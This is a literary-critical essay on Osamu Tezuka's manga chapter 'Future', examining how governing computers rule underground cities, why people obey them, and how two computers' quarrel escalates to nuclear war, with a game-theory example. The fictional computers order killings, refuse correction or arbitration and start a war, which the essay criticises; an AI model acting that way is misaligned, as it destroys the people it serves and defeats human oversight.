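# Governing Computers and Nuclear War in Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix: Future

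## The chapter, its author and the world of 3404

"Future" (*Mirai-hen*) is the second part of *Phoenix*, a manga series by the Japanese artist Osamu Tezuka. In the year 3404, the last humans live in five underground cities, each ruled by a computer. A quarrel between two of the computers leads to a nuclear war that destroys all five cities and their computers about halfway through the book. Anime News Network's *House of 1000 Manga* (2013) remarks with some admiration that the story continues even though all life on Earth ends at that point.

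### Tezuka and Phoenix

Tezuka (1928–1989) dominated Japanese comics and animation after the Second World War, and SF Encyclopedia's *Tezuka Osamu* credits him with setting the standard in both. Readers abroad know him best for *Astro Boy*, the adventures of a robot child. *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu* (Tanaka, 2010) puts his output at more than 700 manga and about 150,000 pages.

In 1945, at sixteen, Tezuka was working in an army arsenal in Osaka when American bombers attacked the city. His supervisors had sent him up the factory watchtower as punishment for drawing comics on the job, and a bomb struck the roof two metres below him, killing the people in the shelter underneath. Tanaka traces Tezuka's lasting mistrust of military leaders and politicians, and his fear of what scientific knowledge could do in the wrong hands, to this experience. Tezuka then trained as a doctor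 but chose to draw for a living. Godart (2013), in *Tezuka Osamu's Circle of Life*, sees no reason to doubt the story of the bombing, but points out that Tezuka told it with care and that Japanese biologists and Buddhist thinkers had long shared his doubts about technological progress. Nuclear war was already an old subject for Tezuka by the time of "Future". In *The Future World* (1951), human leaders run a war in which two hostile powers, stand-ins for the United States and the Soviet Union, almost wipe each other out.

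*Phoenix* consists of twelve parts, each of which can be read alone. They are connected by the Phoenix, a firebird whose blood gives eternal life to anyone who drinks it, and by a group of characters who die in one age and return in another. Tezuka made a first attempt at the series in 1954, began the main sequence in 1967 and left it unfinished at his death. The stories alternate between past and future and draw closer to the present as they go. "Dawn", the first, takes place in Japan around the year 240. "Future" was published second but comes last in the order of events, so Tezuka had already shown readers how the series' human history ends before he drew nearly all of the rest. *Phoenix Volume 2*, a post on the comics blog MadInkBeard, suggests that "Future" can also be seen as the point where the series starts over, since its last pages lead back to a hunter from "Dawn".

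### Publication

The chapter ran in the magazine COM from December 1967 to September 1968, according to *Phoenix*, the entry on Tezuka's official website. "Dawn" had finished there a month before. Tezuka had founded COM as a place for experimental work, and EBSCO's reference article *Phoenix (manga)* treats the series as his turn from adventure stories towards comics for adults. The machine rulers of "Future" so belong to his more ambitious work, although he still drew the round, cartoonish figures of his children's stories.

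The American publisher Viz released "Future" in English in 2002, before any other part of the series. It was a large single volume called *A Tale of the Future*, which Anime News Network describes as a kind of test run. Viz published "Dawn" next in a smaller format, reissued "Future" in that format in December 2004, and had the whole series available in English by 2008, but the series then went out of print. Kodansha (2026) has announced a new edition, with art restored to the look of the original magazine pages. It will use a revised version of the same translation, which Tezuka's company commissioned from Jared Cook, Shinji Sakamoto and Frederik L. Schodt during his lifetime. Penguin Random House's *Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix Series* lists the first volume, with "Dawn" and "Future", for 16 March 2027.

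Until then, most people who read about the chapter in English will know it from summaries, and the plot outline below is based on summaries too. The two fullest cite page numbers, MadInkBeard from the Viz translation and Godart from a Japanese edition. Godart focuses on Tezuka's ideas about life and evolution, gives the war one sentence and doesn't mention the computers. The synopsis on the official website doesn't mention them either, so MadInkBeard is the main source for the quarrel between the computers.

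The summaries also disagree on a few names and one date. Publishers Weekly's *Phoenix*, a review of the 2002 volume, sets the story in 3034, which is most likely a slip. The blurb in Goodreads' *Phoenix, Volume 2* gives the same year, but it was probably copied from the review, since they share some wording. The official website, MadInkBeard and Kodansha's new edition all give 3404, which fits Godart's "thirty-fifth century". It also fits EBSCO's statement that more than three thousand years separate the chapter from "Dawn", which would be false if the story were set in 3034.

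The Japanese city is Yamato in the official synopsis, EBSCO's article and the publisher's description of the new edition, but MadInkBeard calls it Nippon. Both words are names for Japan, and Yamato is the better choice because Tezuka's own website uses it. Spellings of other names also vary. Rock is sometimes Roc, Tamami appears once as Tamani, and her species, the Moopies, is also spelled Moopees and, in Godart, "nupi".

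### Five cities under the ground

By 3404 people can no longer live on the surface of the Earth. Viz's description, reprinted in *More Tezuka From Viz* (Green, 2002), blames several nuclear wars and a poisoned atmosphere, and Publishers Weekly also mentions a series of wars. MadInkBeard found only unnamed calamities in the book and guessed that humans had caused them. Godart mentions the snow of a nuclear winter on the ground when the main characters first come up to the surface, before the final war has begun, which fits Viz's account. If that account is right, the people of the five cities are descendants of survivors, living in shelters that an earlier nuclear war made necessary.

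The shelters are comfortable enough, and Viz compared the cities to huge shopping malls. Each city is ruled by an enormous "governing computer". Yamato's is named Hallelujah. Its opponent in the quarrel governs Lengud, which MadInkBeard, reading a map in the book, places about where Moscow would be.

Life in the cities has gone stale. People dress in the styles of earlier centuries and long for the Earth as it was. Moopies, aliens who can take any shape, can satisfy that longing by putting a human into a trance and sharing visions of a vanished world. In *Phoenix*, a review of the Viz volume, Crandol writes that the government hunts moopies because the experience is more addictive than the deadliest drug. Crandol also reads the ban as a jab at Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, when the country was modernising rapidly and people missed what they had lost. This reading is plausible for a story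 that began in 1967, but it is Crandol's interpretation, not Tezuka's.

Five characters carry the plot:

- Masato Yamanobe is a young space patrolman of the second class in Yamato.
- Tamami, the companion he loves, is a Moopie who has taken the form of a young woman.
- Rock, Masato's superior, carries out the orders of Hallelujah and wants to stop what he regards as the decay of human culture.
- Dr. Saruta, a very old scientist with a large and lumpy nose, lives in a dome on the surface and tries to recreate extinct animals. Men with his face and a similar name appear throughout *Phoenix*.
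- The Phoenix stands above the human quarrels, and for Tezuka it represented life itself.

### The plot

Masato has been hiding Tamami in Yamato because Hallelujah has ordered the death of every Moopie. Rock discovers the secret and tells him to kill her. Masato nearly obeys but cannot do it, and he escapes with her to the surface, where the Phoenix guides them to Saruta's dome. Saruta's work is going badly because his creatures die outside the glass tubes where he grew them. The Phoenix has told him that he will never succeed, that the Earth is sick, and that a person will come to save it. Below ground, in the uproar over the escape, Hallelujah quarrels with Lengud's computer, and the nuclear war that follows destroys all five cities. The only survivors are Masato, Tamami, Saruta and Masato's enemy Rock.

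The Phoenix then shows Masato a universe that is alive at every scale, from the inside of a particle to the whole of space. It tells him that humanity took a mistaken course and has to begin again, and it grants him eternal life so that he can watch over the new beginning. His companions die, and Masato lives alone for so long that he loses his body. Meanwhile, life evolves again in the sea and eventually produces humans, who set out to hunt the Phoenix as their predecessors did in "Dawn".

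### What an electronic brain was

A Japanese reader of 1967 could have called Hallelujah an electronic brain, *denshi zunō*. Newspapers in several languages had adopted the phrase as a popular name for the computer in the 1940s, and Yokoso Japan's *Phoenix* (2025), a short introduction to the chapter, still uses it for the system that manages the five cities. When Tezuka was drawing "Future", computers filled whole rooms and belonged to banks, railways, universities and government offices. Few readers of COM had probably touched one, but they would have recognised the machines he drew. A reviewer on Goodreads says that the rulers of his cities look like giant computers from the 1950s.

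The word "brain" in the phrase suggested a thing that thinks, but computers had impressed the public by doing arithmetic faster than any clerk and without a clerk's mistakes. Combining these ideas easily leads to the idea of a machine that thinks about everything and is never wrong. Publishers Weekly calls the governing computers "infallible", and an Icelandic reader on Goodreads noticed that each of the two computers at war is convinced it is infallible.

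"Artificial intelligence" had been the name of a research field since a group of American scientists launched it at a summer workshop in 1956, but in 1967 it was not yet an everyday term in Japan. Later English descriptions of the chapter don't use it either. Viz wrote of an enormous computer in 2002, and the blurb for Penguin Random House's *Osamu Tezuka's Phoenix Deluxe Hardcover Collection 1* refers to a "machine-run society". Calling Hallelujah an AI applies a later term, which is reasonable for a machine that forms its own conclusions and gives orders. But the term can mislead present-day readers, who will think of systems that learn from large quantities of text and are well known for making mistakes. Electronic brains had a reputation for being right, which makes the obedience of Tezuka's characters easier to understand.

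Tezuka was ambivalent about what people would gain from such machines. In an essay for the magazine Weekly Yomiuri, which his official website excerpts in *Message for Earth*, he wrote that computers free humans from production and intellectual work. But he then suggested that perhaps people are really banished from that work and become "mere slaves of computers".

The cities of 3404 let machines decide what a community should do, and not only supply facts or carry out decisions. This can be called delegating political judgement. If a city is short of food, a computer that reports how much is left supplies a fact, and one that shares out the rations under a council's rules carries out a decision. If the computer also decides who should go hungry, and the council has no say, the city has delegated its political judgement. Yamato still has a mayor, who argues with Rock about what the citizens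 may eat and wear, but Hallelujah decided that the Moopies had to die.

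## How the computer governs the city and why people obey

Hallelujah governs Yamato by issuing orders, and people carry them out. In four episodes before the war, Rock and the mayor argue about what citizens may wear and eat, the government hunts the Moopies, Rock leaves his girlfriend because the computer tells him to, and Masato receives an order to kill Tamami. The people of Yamato let the computer make decisions about taste, public policy, private life and killing, and the men who act on those decisions respond to their own doubts in very different ways.

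### From decision to act

Tezuka spends few pages on how this government works. One Goodreads reader enjoyed the idea of cities run by a central computer and wanted to see more of them. The chapter mostly shows what happens once an order has arrived and somebody has to act on it, and is less clear about what happens before that. Hallelujah's orders extend even to one official's love life, so it must receive a good deal of information about the people it governs. But MadInkBeard, the fullest account of this government, mentions nobody who asks the machine a question or gives it evidence to consider.

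The computer issues both general rules and orders to individuals. Its command to kill every Moopie is much like a law, while its command to Rock to leave his girlfriend is closer to a verdict or an instruction from a superior officer. In Yamato one machine does all of this, whereas modern states usually divide these tasks among different bodies, so that a court can correct an official and a parliament can change the law that the court applies.

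Rock is the link between the machine and everyone else, and his position leaves some room for human judgement. Hallelujah's order covered Moopies in general, and Rock told Masato to kill Tamami. He could presumably have sent another patrolman, so the cruellest part of the order, the choice of Masato to carry it out, may well have been Rock's own.

Hallelujah gives no reasons in any of these episodes, at least as critics describe them, and nobody can appeal. The mayor argues with Rock, who did not make the decision and apparently cannot change it. This follows from the belief, held by the computers and their servants, that a computer's conclusion cannot be wrong. Appeals exist to correct mistakes, so if the computer never makes any, an appeal is pointless and even a request for reasons looks like a waste of time.

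### Old clothes and food

The dispute between Rock and the mayor over nostalgic clothing has the lowest stakes of the four. MadInkBeard takes it as an example of how closely Hallelujah regulates the city, but does not say which side each man takes. Rock worries about cultural decay, so he probably objects to the clothing while the mayor speaks for the people who wear it.

A computer can at least narrow the choice of how to share food by calculating from the stocks, but no calculation can settle whether a woman in 3404 should wear a dress from an earlier century. Her dress becomes a matter for government only after someone has decided that longing for the past is harmful, which is a judgement about how people ought to live. Hallelujah's authority over questions like sharing food seems to have spread to judgements of this kind.

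Japanese readers over thirty could remember a government that interfered with both. During the Second World War the state rationed rice, introduced a civilian uniform for men and campaigned against luxury. Tezuka grew up under those rules and may have had them in mind, although the scene works just as well without the comparison.

The mayor is the only public official who voices doubts about the computer's rule, and this leads to an argument with Rock about dress. In an ordinary city, a mayor could overrule a senior official on such a matter, put it to a council or try to win over the voters. The mayor of Yamato has kept his title, but he has to plead with Rock, who carries out the computer's orders.

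### The ban on Moopies as a policy

The Moopies pose a more serious problem than old clothes do, and the government has a case for banning them. Publishers Weekly says that they induce hallucinogenic fantasies, Penguin Random House says that they can affect human perception, and Crandol stresses addiction. The visions are more attractive than life in an underground city, and people who have experienced them want more. A person in a trance does no work and looks after nobody. The last humans alive live in the five cities and depend on each other and on their machines for everything, so a habit that spread through the population could wipe them out.

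A computer has a better claim to authority on some steps of this argument than on others. How many people visit Moopies, and how many of them can stop, are questions of fact. Whether a life spent partly in beautiful visions is worse than a life without them is a question of value, and the people who long for the old Earth might answer it differently from Rock. The last step, from the harm to the remedy, weighs the welfare of humans against the lives of the Moopies. Hallelujah decided all of this at once when it ordered the Moopies killed.

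The government could have taken milder measures, such as forbidding the trances but leaving the Moopies alone, or sending the Moopies away. Yamato has a space patrol, and Rock still has the means to leave the planet after the war. According to *Headscratchers / Phoenix (1954)*, a TV Tropes page where fans discuss puzzles in the plot, he invites Masato to go into space with him. Tezuka had already used exile as a solution in the first *Astro Boy* story. In Tanaka's retelling, aliens who look almost exactly like humans take refuge on Earth, and the humans welcome them until food runs short and fighting breaks out. Astro Boy, who belongs to neither side, makes peace by arranging for half of each group to settle on another planet, whereas nobody in "Future" negotiates for the Moopies.

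The policy makes sense only if Moopies are a kind of drug, which a government can destroy without considering its wishes. Rock sees Tamami in a similar way. He says she is not human and, according to fans on TV Tropes, regards her as little more than an animal. The publisher of the new English edition calls the government's actions "genocide", which is accurate if Moopies are persons. Tezuka gives readers good reason to think they are. Tamami is Masato's companion, and Crandol describes her as having become as close to him as a wife. Even Rock's view of her as an animal would hardly justify the order in Tezuka's eyes, since respect for the life of every living creature is one of the four features Tanaka finds throughout his work.

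### Nostalgia and modernisation

The quarrel over clothes gives some support to Crandol's reading of the ban as a criticism of postwar Japan. In both cases, people try to recover a lost world and the authorities want them to stop. The Moopies recreate the lost Earth most completely, and the government goes after them hardest. On this reading, Hallelujah stands for a modernising state that sees its citizens' memories as an obstacle.

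Doubts about progress were much older in Japan than the 1950s, however. Godart connects Tezuka with the biologist Oka Asajirō (1866–1944), whose books sold very widely before the war. Oka argued that every dominant species owes its success to some feature that keeps developing until it destroys the species, and that intelligence and free hands would do this to humans. He offered this theory in answer to "progress and enlightenment", the official ideology of the Meiji period (1868–1912), when Japan first industrialised. Buddhist writers likewise held that decline follows every advance. Godart thinks Tezuka had probably heard of Oka. If he had, the chapter may owe as much to this long argument about civilisation as to the mood of the years when Tezuka drew it.

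According to EBSCO's article on *Phoenix*, however, the satire in the future parts feels universal, while Tezuka's criticism of Japan is concentrated in the historical parts. The chapter supports this to some extent, since computers rule the other cities as well as Yamato. But both readings can be true, because Tezuka could have drawn on a conflict he saw on the streets of Japan and presented it in a way that readers in other countries would recognise from their own.

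Whichever country it is aimed at, the satire is only partly sympathetic to nostalgia. The visions really are addictive, and they bring nothing back. Saruta's attempt to restore the old world through science also fails. Rock is partly right about the state of humanity, since the story treats the decline he has noticed as real. In Godart's summary, the Phoenix tells Saruta that human civilisation itself is the disease afflicting the cosmos. Rock responds to the decline with more control by machines and the killing of the Moopies.

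### Rock at the railway

Only the order to leave his girlfriend requires a sacrifice from Rock. Tezuka draws their parting almost without words. MadInkBeard describes how the noise of a passing train covers the conversation, leaving only the woman's repeated "no" for the reader. She cries and kisses him, and on the next page he pushes her away. Rock stands straight and still throughout, with his hands in his pockets. MadInkBeard admires how much the scene conveys through posture, and sees in it a contrast between a man who behaves like a machine and a woman who is plainly human.

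The noise of the train also hides whatever explanation Rock gives, if he gives one at all. Hallelujah's order overrides his wishes and decides the woman's future as well as his, but it goes only to him. She has even less say in it than he has, and she learns of it from him beside a railway line.

It is unclear why the computer wants the couple to separate, but this decision differs from the ban on Moopies, which can at least be defended as protecting the city. Rock's love affair concerns two people, and they know best whether it makes them happy. Even if the computer correctly predicted that the relationship would fail or distract an official from his work, that would not oblige Rock to end it, because people may reasonably choose a love affair that has poor prospects.

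Rock expresses his anger at the computer only after the woman has gone. He did not want to leave her, but he did because he had orders. This makes him more interesting than the ruthless pursuer described in the publisher's blurb. He still has his own judgement and knows what he would have preferred, but he obeys anyway.

He still regards Tamami as less than human after the war, when Hallelujah no longer exists to give him orders, so he seems to have agreed with the computer about the Moopies all along. He did not agree with it about his girlfriend, but he obeyed then too. Anyone watching him, including Hallelujah, would have had trouble telling whether he agreed or was only submitting.

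### Why people obey

The claim that Hallelujah is infallible explains much of Rock's behaviour. If he accepts it, he must conclude that he is mistaken whenever he disagrees with the computer, and the more strongly he doubts it, the less he can trust his own judgement. He may still be unhappy or even furious about the order, but he has no argument against it.

One Goodreads reader noticed parallels between the computers of "Future" and the Oracle in "Dawn". Both give answers that people cannot check, and people obey because of the source rather than the reasoning. The parallel suggests that the people of 3404 have exchanged one oracle for another. A computer's record of correct sums makes it more credible than an oracle, but that record is little help in judging whether it is right to kill the Moopies.

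People can obey the computer without believing in it. Penguin Random House calls Rock ambitious, and anyone who wants to rise in Yamato has an obvious motive to please Hallelujah. His zeal against decadence is another motive, since the computer's orders often give him what he wants. Fear also plays a part, at least for the patrolmen below him. The official synopsis on Tezuka's website opens with the authorities searching for Masato on suspicion of hiding Tamami, so people in Yamato know that disobedience has consequences.

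The chapter allows a better defence of the system than ambition or fear. Humans governed themselves for thousands of years and, if the accounts that blame war for the ruined surface are right, made the planet uninhabitable by doing so. The machines have kept the survivors fed and sheltered in five cities, in some comfort. Before the last war, a citizen of Yamato could reasonably have preferred the computer to human rule. The danger from the Moopies is real, and the government tolerates at least some dissent, since the mayor can argue with Rock. It would also be hard to accuse Hallelujah of favouritism, since it makes Rock, its most loyal official, give up the woman he loves.

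This is a reasonable case for letting a computer manage supplies and warn of dangers, and perhaps for trusting it more than a politician when the two disagree about facts. It is a weaker case for obeying the orders that the chapter dwells on. The failure of human rulers to keep the peace is not evidence that a computer can judge whom Rock should love. A computer's impartiality also helps little if its decisions are wrong, and the people of Yamato have no way to find out whether they are.

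### Masato's refusal

Masato begins as one more servant of the system. He has broken the law by secretly hiding Tamami, but until Rock discovers her, he continues to serve in the patrol and does not challenge the law itself. Crandol calls Tamami the last Moopie and says that the government has hunted her race to the brink of extinction. People in positions like Masato's must have carried out many of the orders in that hunt, and nothing suggests that he objected to them.

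Hallelujah and Rock have decided that Masato must kill Tamami, whom he loves, and for a while he accepts that the decision is theirs. Then he finds that he cannot do it. In MadInkBeard's quotation from the English edition, he tells her in tears that he has long been cold-hearted, "a machine… like Roc!", and that she has finally made him "think like a human". The remark comes on page 25 of more than 280, so Tezuka establishes the contrast between the two men well before the computers begin to argue.

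Masato says that Tamami made him think, although a love story would lead one to expect him to say that she made him feel like a human. In the patrol he had stopped asking whether orders were right, and his affection for her makes him ask again. MadInkBeard notes the irony that an alien has to do this for him. The government kills Moopies because they draw people away from reality, but Tamami has the opposite effect on Masato, making him see what he is about to do.

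Rock and Masato both have feelings that conflict with their orders. Masato acts on his feelings instead of carrying out his orders and loses his career and home, while Rock keeps his place in the hierarchy but remains angry. When the two fight, Tezuka uses thick, brushy lines and a large close-up, both rare in a book that mostly shows its characters from a distance.

Tanaka draws a similar contrast between two robots of the 1950s. Astro Boy thinks for himself and often struggles to decide whose side to take when other robots rebel against humans. Gigantor, a giant robot created by the artist Yokoyama Mitsuteru, obeys whoever controls him, so he can fight for justice in one episode and for a villain in the next. In "Future", Rock has chosen to obey a machine as Gigantor obeys his controller, while Masato faces a dilemma like Astro Boy's.

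Whether the refusal is convincing depends partly on the romance, and readers disagree about it. Anime News Network's review calls the love between Masato and Tamami unconvincing and one of Tezuka's sappier efforts. One Goodreads reviewer found it surprisingly touching, while another was annoyed that the men in the book treat its main female character as little more than an object of desire. A reader who does not believe in the couple may see Masato's change of heart as a device to get him out of the city. The refusal is also narrow. Masato spares Tamami because he loves her, a reason that would not stop a patrolman with no attachment to his victim, and he says nothing about the other Moopies or about Hallelujah's right to give such orders.

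Even so, his situation shows how obedience has harmed the city. Hallelujah gives no reasons for its orders. If it did, an official who knew the people concerned might notice a mistake, as Masato could have in Tamami's case. Officials also get out of practice at judging for themselves. Masato needed a shock to start again after what he calls a long time, and Rock never lets his judgement interfere with his work. Because nobody can appeal, anyone who disagrees with an order must carry it out or become a criminal. Masato cannot ask for a delay or propose another way of dealing with Tamami, so he runs, and the quarrel with Lengud begins in the uproar that follows.

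## How a quarrel between two computers becomes a nuclear war

In "Future", a manhunt leads to the war. Derik Badman, the critic who writes MadInkBeard, takes only a few sentences to explain how, and other accounts are even shorter. Some of the steps from manhunt to war are well supported, but others are guesswork.

### From the escape to the war

In the official synopsis, the war begins while Masato and Tamami are at Saruta's dome, but Badman writes that the computers' quarrel started in the excitement over the couple's escape. Both accounts can be right if the quarrel began while the couple were on the run and became a war after they reached the dome. In that case, they were in neither Yamato nor Lengud when the weapons went off, and neither city could have handed them over.

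Badman does not say what the computers disagreed about, but it was most likely the fugitives. People who flee one state often ask another for asylum, and the first state may then demand extradition, the formal return of a wanted person. If Masato asked Lengud for help and its computer agreed, Hallelujah would have had a reason to quarrel with it. This would also explain how a second city became involved in Yamato's hunt for a disobedient patrolman. But neither Badman nor the official synopsis mentions asylum or extradition, so both are unconfirmed, as are Hallelujah's demands, the answer it received and the name of Lengud's computer. The quarrel may also have had a different cause. For example, patrolmen from Yamato could have chased the couple towards Lengud, and its computer could have mistaken the patrolmen for attackers.

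The Icelandic reader's remark on Goodreads and the word "infallible" in Publishers Weekly are slightly better evidence that each computer insisted it was right. The Publishers Weekly reviewer must have used the word either ironically or to describe what people in the cities believed, since the same paragraph reports that the cities blow each other up. Neither source quotes the computers, so their exact words are also unconfirmed.

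Badman says the story explicitly presents the computers as the cause of the destruction. The war was accidental in the sense that no human government decided to start it, though it may have been entirely deliberate on Hallelujah's part. It is less clear whether the computers fired the weapons directly or ordered people to fire them, as Hallelujah ordered people to kill Moopies.

No critic describes an attempt by human officials to stop the war. The mayor of Yamato had been willing to argue about food and clothing, so he probably had something to say about a nuclear attack, but his part in the crisis is unconfirmed. Rock survives, so he must have left Yamato in time. It is unclear from the summaries whether he was still chasing Masato or running for his own life, though the difference matters a good deal in judging him.

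The destruction of the other three cities is the most obscure step. Badman describes the five cities attacking each other, and Yokoso Japan describes all five entering a total war, but neither explains why cities with no known part in the quarrel joined in. They may have had alliances with Yamato or Lengud, or one of the two computers may have fired at every possible enemy at once. A Goodreads reviewer, Melos Han-Tani, found it grim, nuts and funny that the last five colonies "just explode", which suggests that Tezuka shows the result without much explanation.

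### When two infallible machines disagree

Both computers claim to be infallible, but they cannot both be if they contradict each other, whatever they actually quarrelled about. Suppose Hallelujah reports that Masato and Tamami are hiding in Lengud, and Lengud's computer reports that they are not. One of these reports must be false, so the machine that made it is fallible. An outsider can work out that at least one machine is fallible without knowing where the couple are or how either computer works.

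The computers would have trouble reaching this conclusion. Hallelujah assumes that its own conclusions are true, so when Lengud's computer contradicts it, Hallelujah can infer only that the other machine has failed. Lengud's computer infers the same about Hallelujah. Each new disagreement then gives both computers more evidence that the other is defective and no reason to check their own work.

Admitting even a very small chance of error would change this. Suppose each computer answers 999 out of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and both know this. When they give opposite answers, exactly one of them is wrong. The chance that Hallelujah is wrong and Lengud is right is 0.001 × 0.999, and the chance of the reverse is the same. Hallelujah should therefore consider itself as likely to be wrong as right, although it was almost certain of its answer before it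 learned Lengud's. It should then compare evidence with Lengud. If Hallelujah instead puts its own error rate at zero, it will always conclude that Lengud is wrong, however good Lengud's record is.

This argument applies to matters of fact, but the computers could disagree about policy even if both really were infallible calculators. Hallelujah might aim to keep order in Yamato, and correctly work out that the return of the fugitives would discourage others from disobeying. Lengud's computer might aim to raise the standing of its own city, and correctly work out that sheltering them would do so. One would conclude that the couple must go back and the other that they must stay. Neither would have made a mistake, and further calculation would not bring them to agree, because their aims differ.

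Two infallible computers with the necessary information would agree on matters of fact, such as where the fugitives are, but they could still disagree about what to do with them. People who trust the computers can easily miss this difference and assume that any quarrel will end once both machines have finished calculating. A computer that made the same assumption would be badly unprepared for a rival that understood its argument perfectly and still refused to agree.

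Tezuka had long been interested in conflicts in which both sides think they are right. Tanaka finds in *The Future World* the idea that there is no "absolute justice", because everything depends on its relation to other things. Tanaka also takes *Adolf*, the long war story Tezuka began in 1983, to show that every nation justifies its conduct by claiming to act justly, and that the result is often great injustice, including to its own citizens. Tanaka does not discuss "Future", but the quarrel fits this pattern well. A governing computer that accepts its own infallibility lacks the private doubts about the justice of its cause that at least a few officials in a human government usually have.

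### Nobody to settle it

Two parties who disagree can still avoid a war if they have an arbiter to settle the dispute. In the world of 3404, three of the five cities had no known stake in the quarrel and could have arbitrated. The five computers could also have voted on a yes-or-no question of fact without risking a tie. The accounts of the chapter mention neither a vote nor an appeal to another city.

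A computer that claims to be infallible will find it hard to accept an arbiter. It would have to agree in advance to a ruling that may go against it, and if it believes that it cannot be wrong, it must regard any such ruling as a mistake. It would also learn nothing from a ruling in its favour, so arbitration offers it only risks. Hallelujah's subjects have no right of appeal for much the same reason. Having no one who can overrule the computer is a hardship for individuals within the city, but it endangers everyone when two cities disagree.

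In a policy dispute, though, an arbiter need not decide who is correct. It could have sent Masato and Tamami to a third city, or had them stay on the surface, where they posed no threat to the order of Yamato. Both computers could have accepted either arrangement without admitting a mistake. The couple had already moved to Saruta's dome, which was close to what a good mediator might have proposed. An infallible computer could accept such a compromise if it understood that the dispute was about aims, but if it treated its policy as a fact, it would see any compromise as partly false.

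### Weapons, and people who could have intervened

In the cities of "Future", the computers that decide who is right also control, directly or through obedient people, the means of destroying whoever disagrees. If someone else had decided whether to use nuclear weapons, Hallelujah and its rival could have exchanged demands for centuries without doing any harm.

Yamato, the Japanese city, takes part in this war as a nuclear power. On 11 December 1967, the month the chapter began to appear, Prime Minister Satō Eisaku told the Japanese parliament that the country would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto its territory. Tezuka had already imagined a nuclear-armed Japan in *The Age of the Deluge* (1955), in which, as Tanaka retells it, a secret Japanese arsenal near the North Pole explodes and the resulting flood puts a third of Japan under water. Most Japanese stories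 about the bomb at that time presented the country as a victim, but in "Future" the people of Yamato are victims of a nuclear war that their own government helped to start.

In the earlier story, *The Age of the Deluge*, the arsenal blows up without any enemy attack. The three remaining cities in "Future" might also have been destroyed by their own weapons, since weapons stored in or near a sealed underground city would endanger it. But Badman describes the cities attacking each other, which counts against this explanation, and nothing in the other accounts favours it.

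People could still have prevented the war if they had been able to overrule the computers. Even with a switch or the formal power to do so, somebody would have had to learn of the danger in time, believe that the machine might be mistaken, and have enough authority to make others stop. In Yamato, the mayor has the doubts and Rock has the authority, but they are on opposite sides of the earlier argument, and neither could easily supply what the other lacks.

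If the computers needed people to fire the weapons, habit would have mattered even more. An operator ordered to fire at Lengud would probably have had no one like Tamami there to make him hesitate, less time to think than Masato had, and the same reason as Rock to distrust his own doubts. The critics never mention such operators, so this is conjecture, but it follows from how people in the city treat other orders.

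Human control does not guarantee peace in Tezuka's stories. The leaders in *The Future World* agree to stop only when there is little left to save, and they embrace and celebrate as poisonous gas starts to fall on them. Tezuka saves them with an unlikely chemical reaction that turns the gas into oxygen. He mocks them for changing their minds so late, but they are capable of it, while the computers in "Future" go on until they have destroyed themselves and everyone else.

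### A worked example

A simple calculation can show how a machine might choose a course that leads to its own destruction. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Tezuka. Suppose Hallelujah and Lengud's computer must each decide whether to yield or stand firm, without knowing the other's decision. If both yield, nothing changes and each scores 0. If only one yields, it scores −1, while the other gets its way and scores +1. If neither yields, there is a nuclear war and each scores −100.

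| Hallelujah's score | Lengud's computer yields | Lengud's computer stands firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hallelujah yields | 0 | −1 |
| Hallelujah stands firm | +1 | −100 |

Game theorists call this situation "chicken", after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The best choice depends on what the other side will do. Let *p* be the chance, in Hallelujah's estimate, that Lengud's computer will yield. The average score that Hallelujah can expect from each choice is then:

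- Standing firm: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−100) = 101*p* − 100
- Yielding: *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = *p* − 1

Standing firm is better when 101*p* − 100 is greater than *p* − 1. Subtracting *p* from both sides and adding 100 gives 100*p* > 99, so *p* must be greater than 0.99. Hallelujah should stand firm only if it thinks its rival is more than 99% likely to yield.

A computer that is 98% sure its rival will come to agree still yields, because standing firm would give it an average score of −1.02, against −0.02 for yielding. It yields even if it has no doubt that it is right about the fugitives. A computer that is completely sure its rival must come to agree puts *p* at 100%. It expects +1 from standing firm and 0 from yielding, so it stands firm.

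If both computers are this sure that the other will yield, both stand firm and the war follows. Their arithmetic is correct, but the probability they put into it is wrong, since neither yields. If both had put the chance of the other yielding at 98%, both would have yielded and the quarrel would have ended at 0.

The mixed case helps to explain how such a dangerous belief could have lasted until 3404. When a computer that is certain quarrels with one that has some doubt, the doubtful one yields. The certain computer therefore wins every quarrel until it meets another that is just as certain. A city whose computer never backed down might have had a long run of successes, and its people could have taken these as further proof that the computer was always right.

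More destructive weapons would not have made such a computer more careful. If the score for war is −1,000,000 instead of −100, the chance of the other side yielding has to exceed 99.9999% for standing firm to be the better choice. This would deter almost any decision-maker with even slight doubt. But a computer that puts the chance at exactly 100% will stand firm however large the loss, because it multiplies the loss by a probability of zero.

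A computer can be certain that it is right without being certain that its rival will yield. If Hallelujah thought that Lengud's computer was defective, it might well expect that computer to persist in its mistake, and Hallelujah ought then to yield to avoid a war. For the disaster in the example to happen, Hallelujah must also believe that its rival will yield. It might reason that the other computer is also infallible and so must reach the same conclusion, or it might simply predict that its rival will yield and treat that prediction as infallible. The first line of reasoning confuses agreement about facts with agreement about aims, and the second extends Hallelujah's claim of infallibility to the behaviour of a machine it does not control.

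Prestige could lead to the same result. The people of Yamato obey Hallelujah largely because they think it cannot be wrong, and a public retreat would suggest that it can. Backing down alone might therefore lose Hallelujah far more than 1 point. If it lost 60, standing firm would be the better choice whenever the chance of the other side yielding was above 40/41, or about 97.6%. The computer that put the chance at 98% would now stand firm as well. Hallelujah could take that 2% risk of destroying the city without being certain of anything about Lengud, as long as it valued its authority at home highly enough.

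### Are the computers illogical?

Badman finds the way the computers cause the war "completely illogical". In Badman's view, they act like madmen, and Tezuka does not dwell on the matter. Badman reads the episode as an expression of the familiar fear that computers will follow "some crazy logic of their own". Badman objects that these machines have no intelligible reason to start this war, not that a machine starts one.

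The worked example answers part of this. A decider can reason correctly at every step and still choose actions that lead to its own destruction, if it starts with a false belief and has no way to correct it. The claim of infallibility supplies such a belief and also prevents its correction. Under the usual rules of probability, a decider that is 100% certain of something cannot become less certain when it receives contrary evidence. Hallelujah would therefore remain just as certain no matter how many times Lengud refused. To an outside observer, this would look a lot like madness, and Badman's phrase about a crazy logic would describe it rather well.

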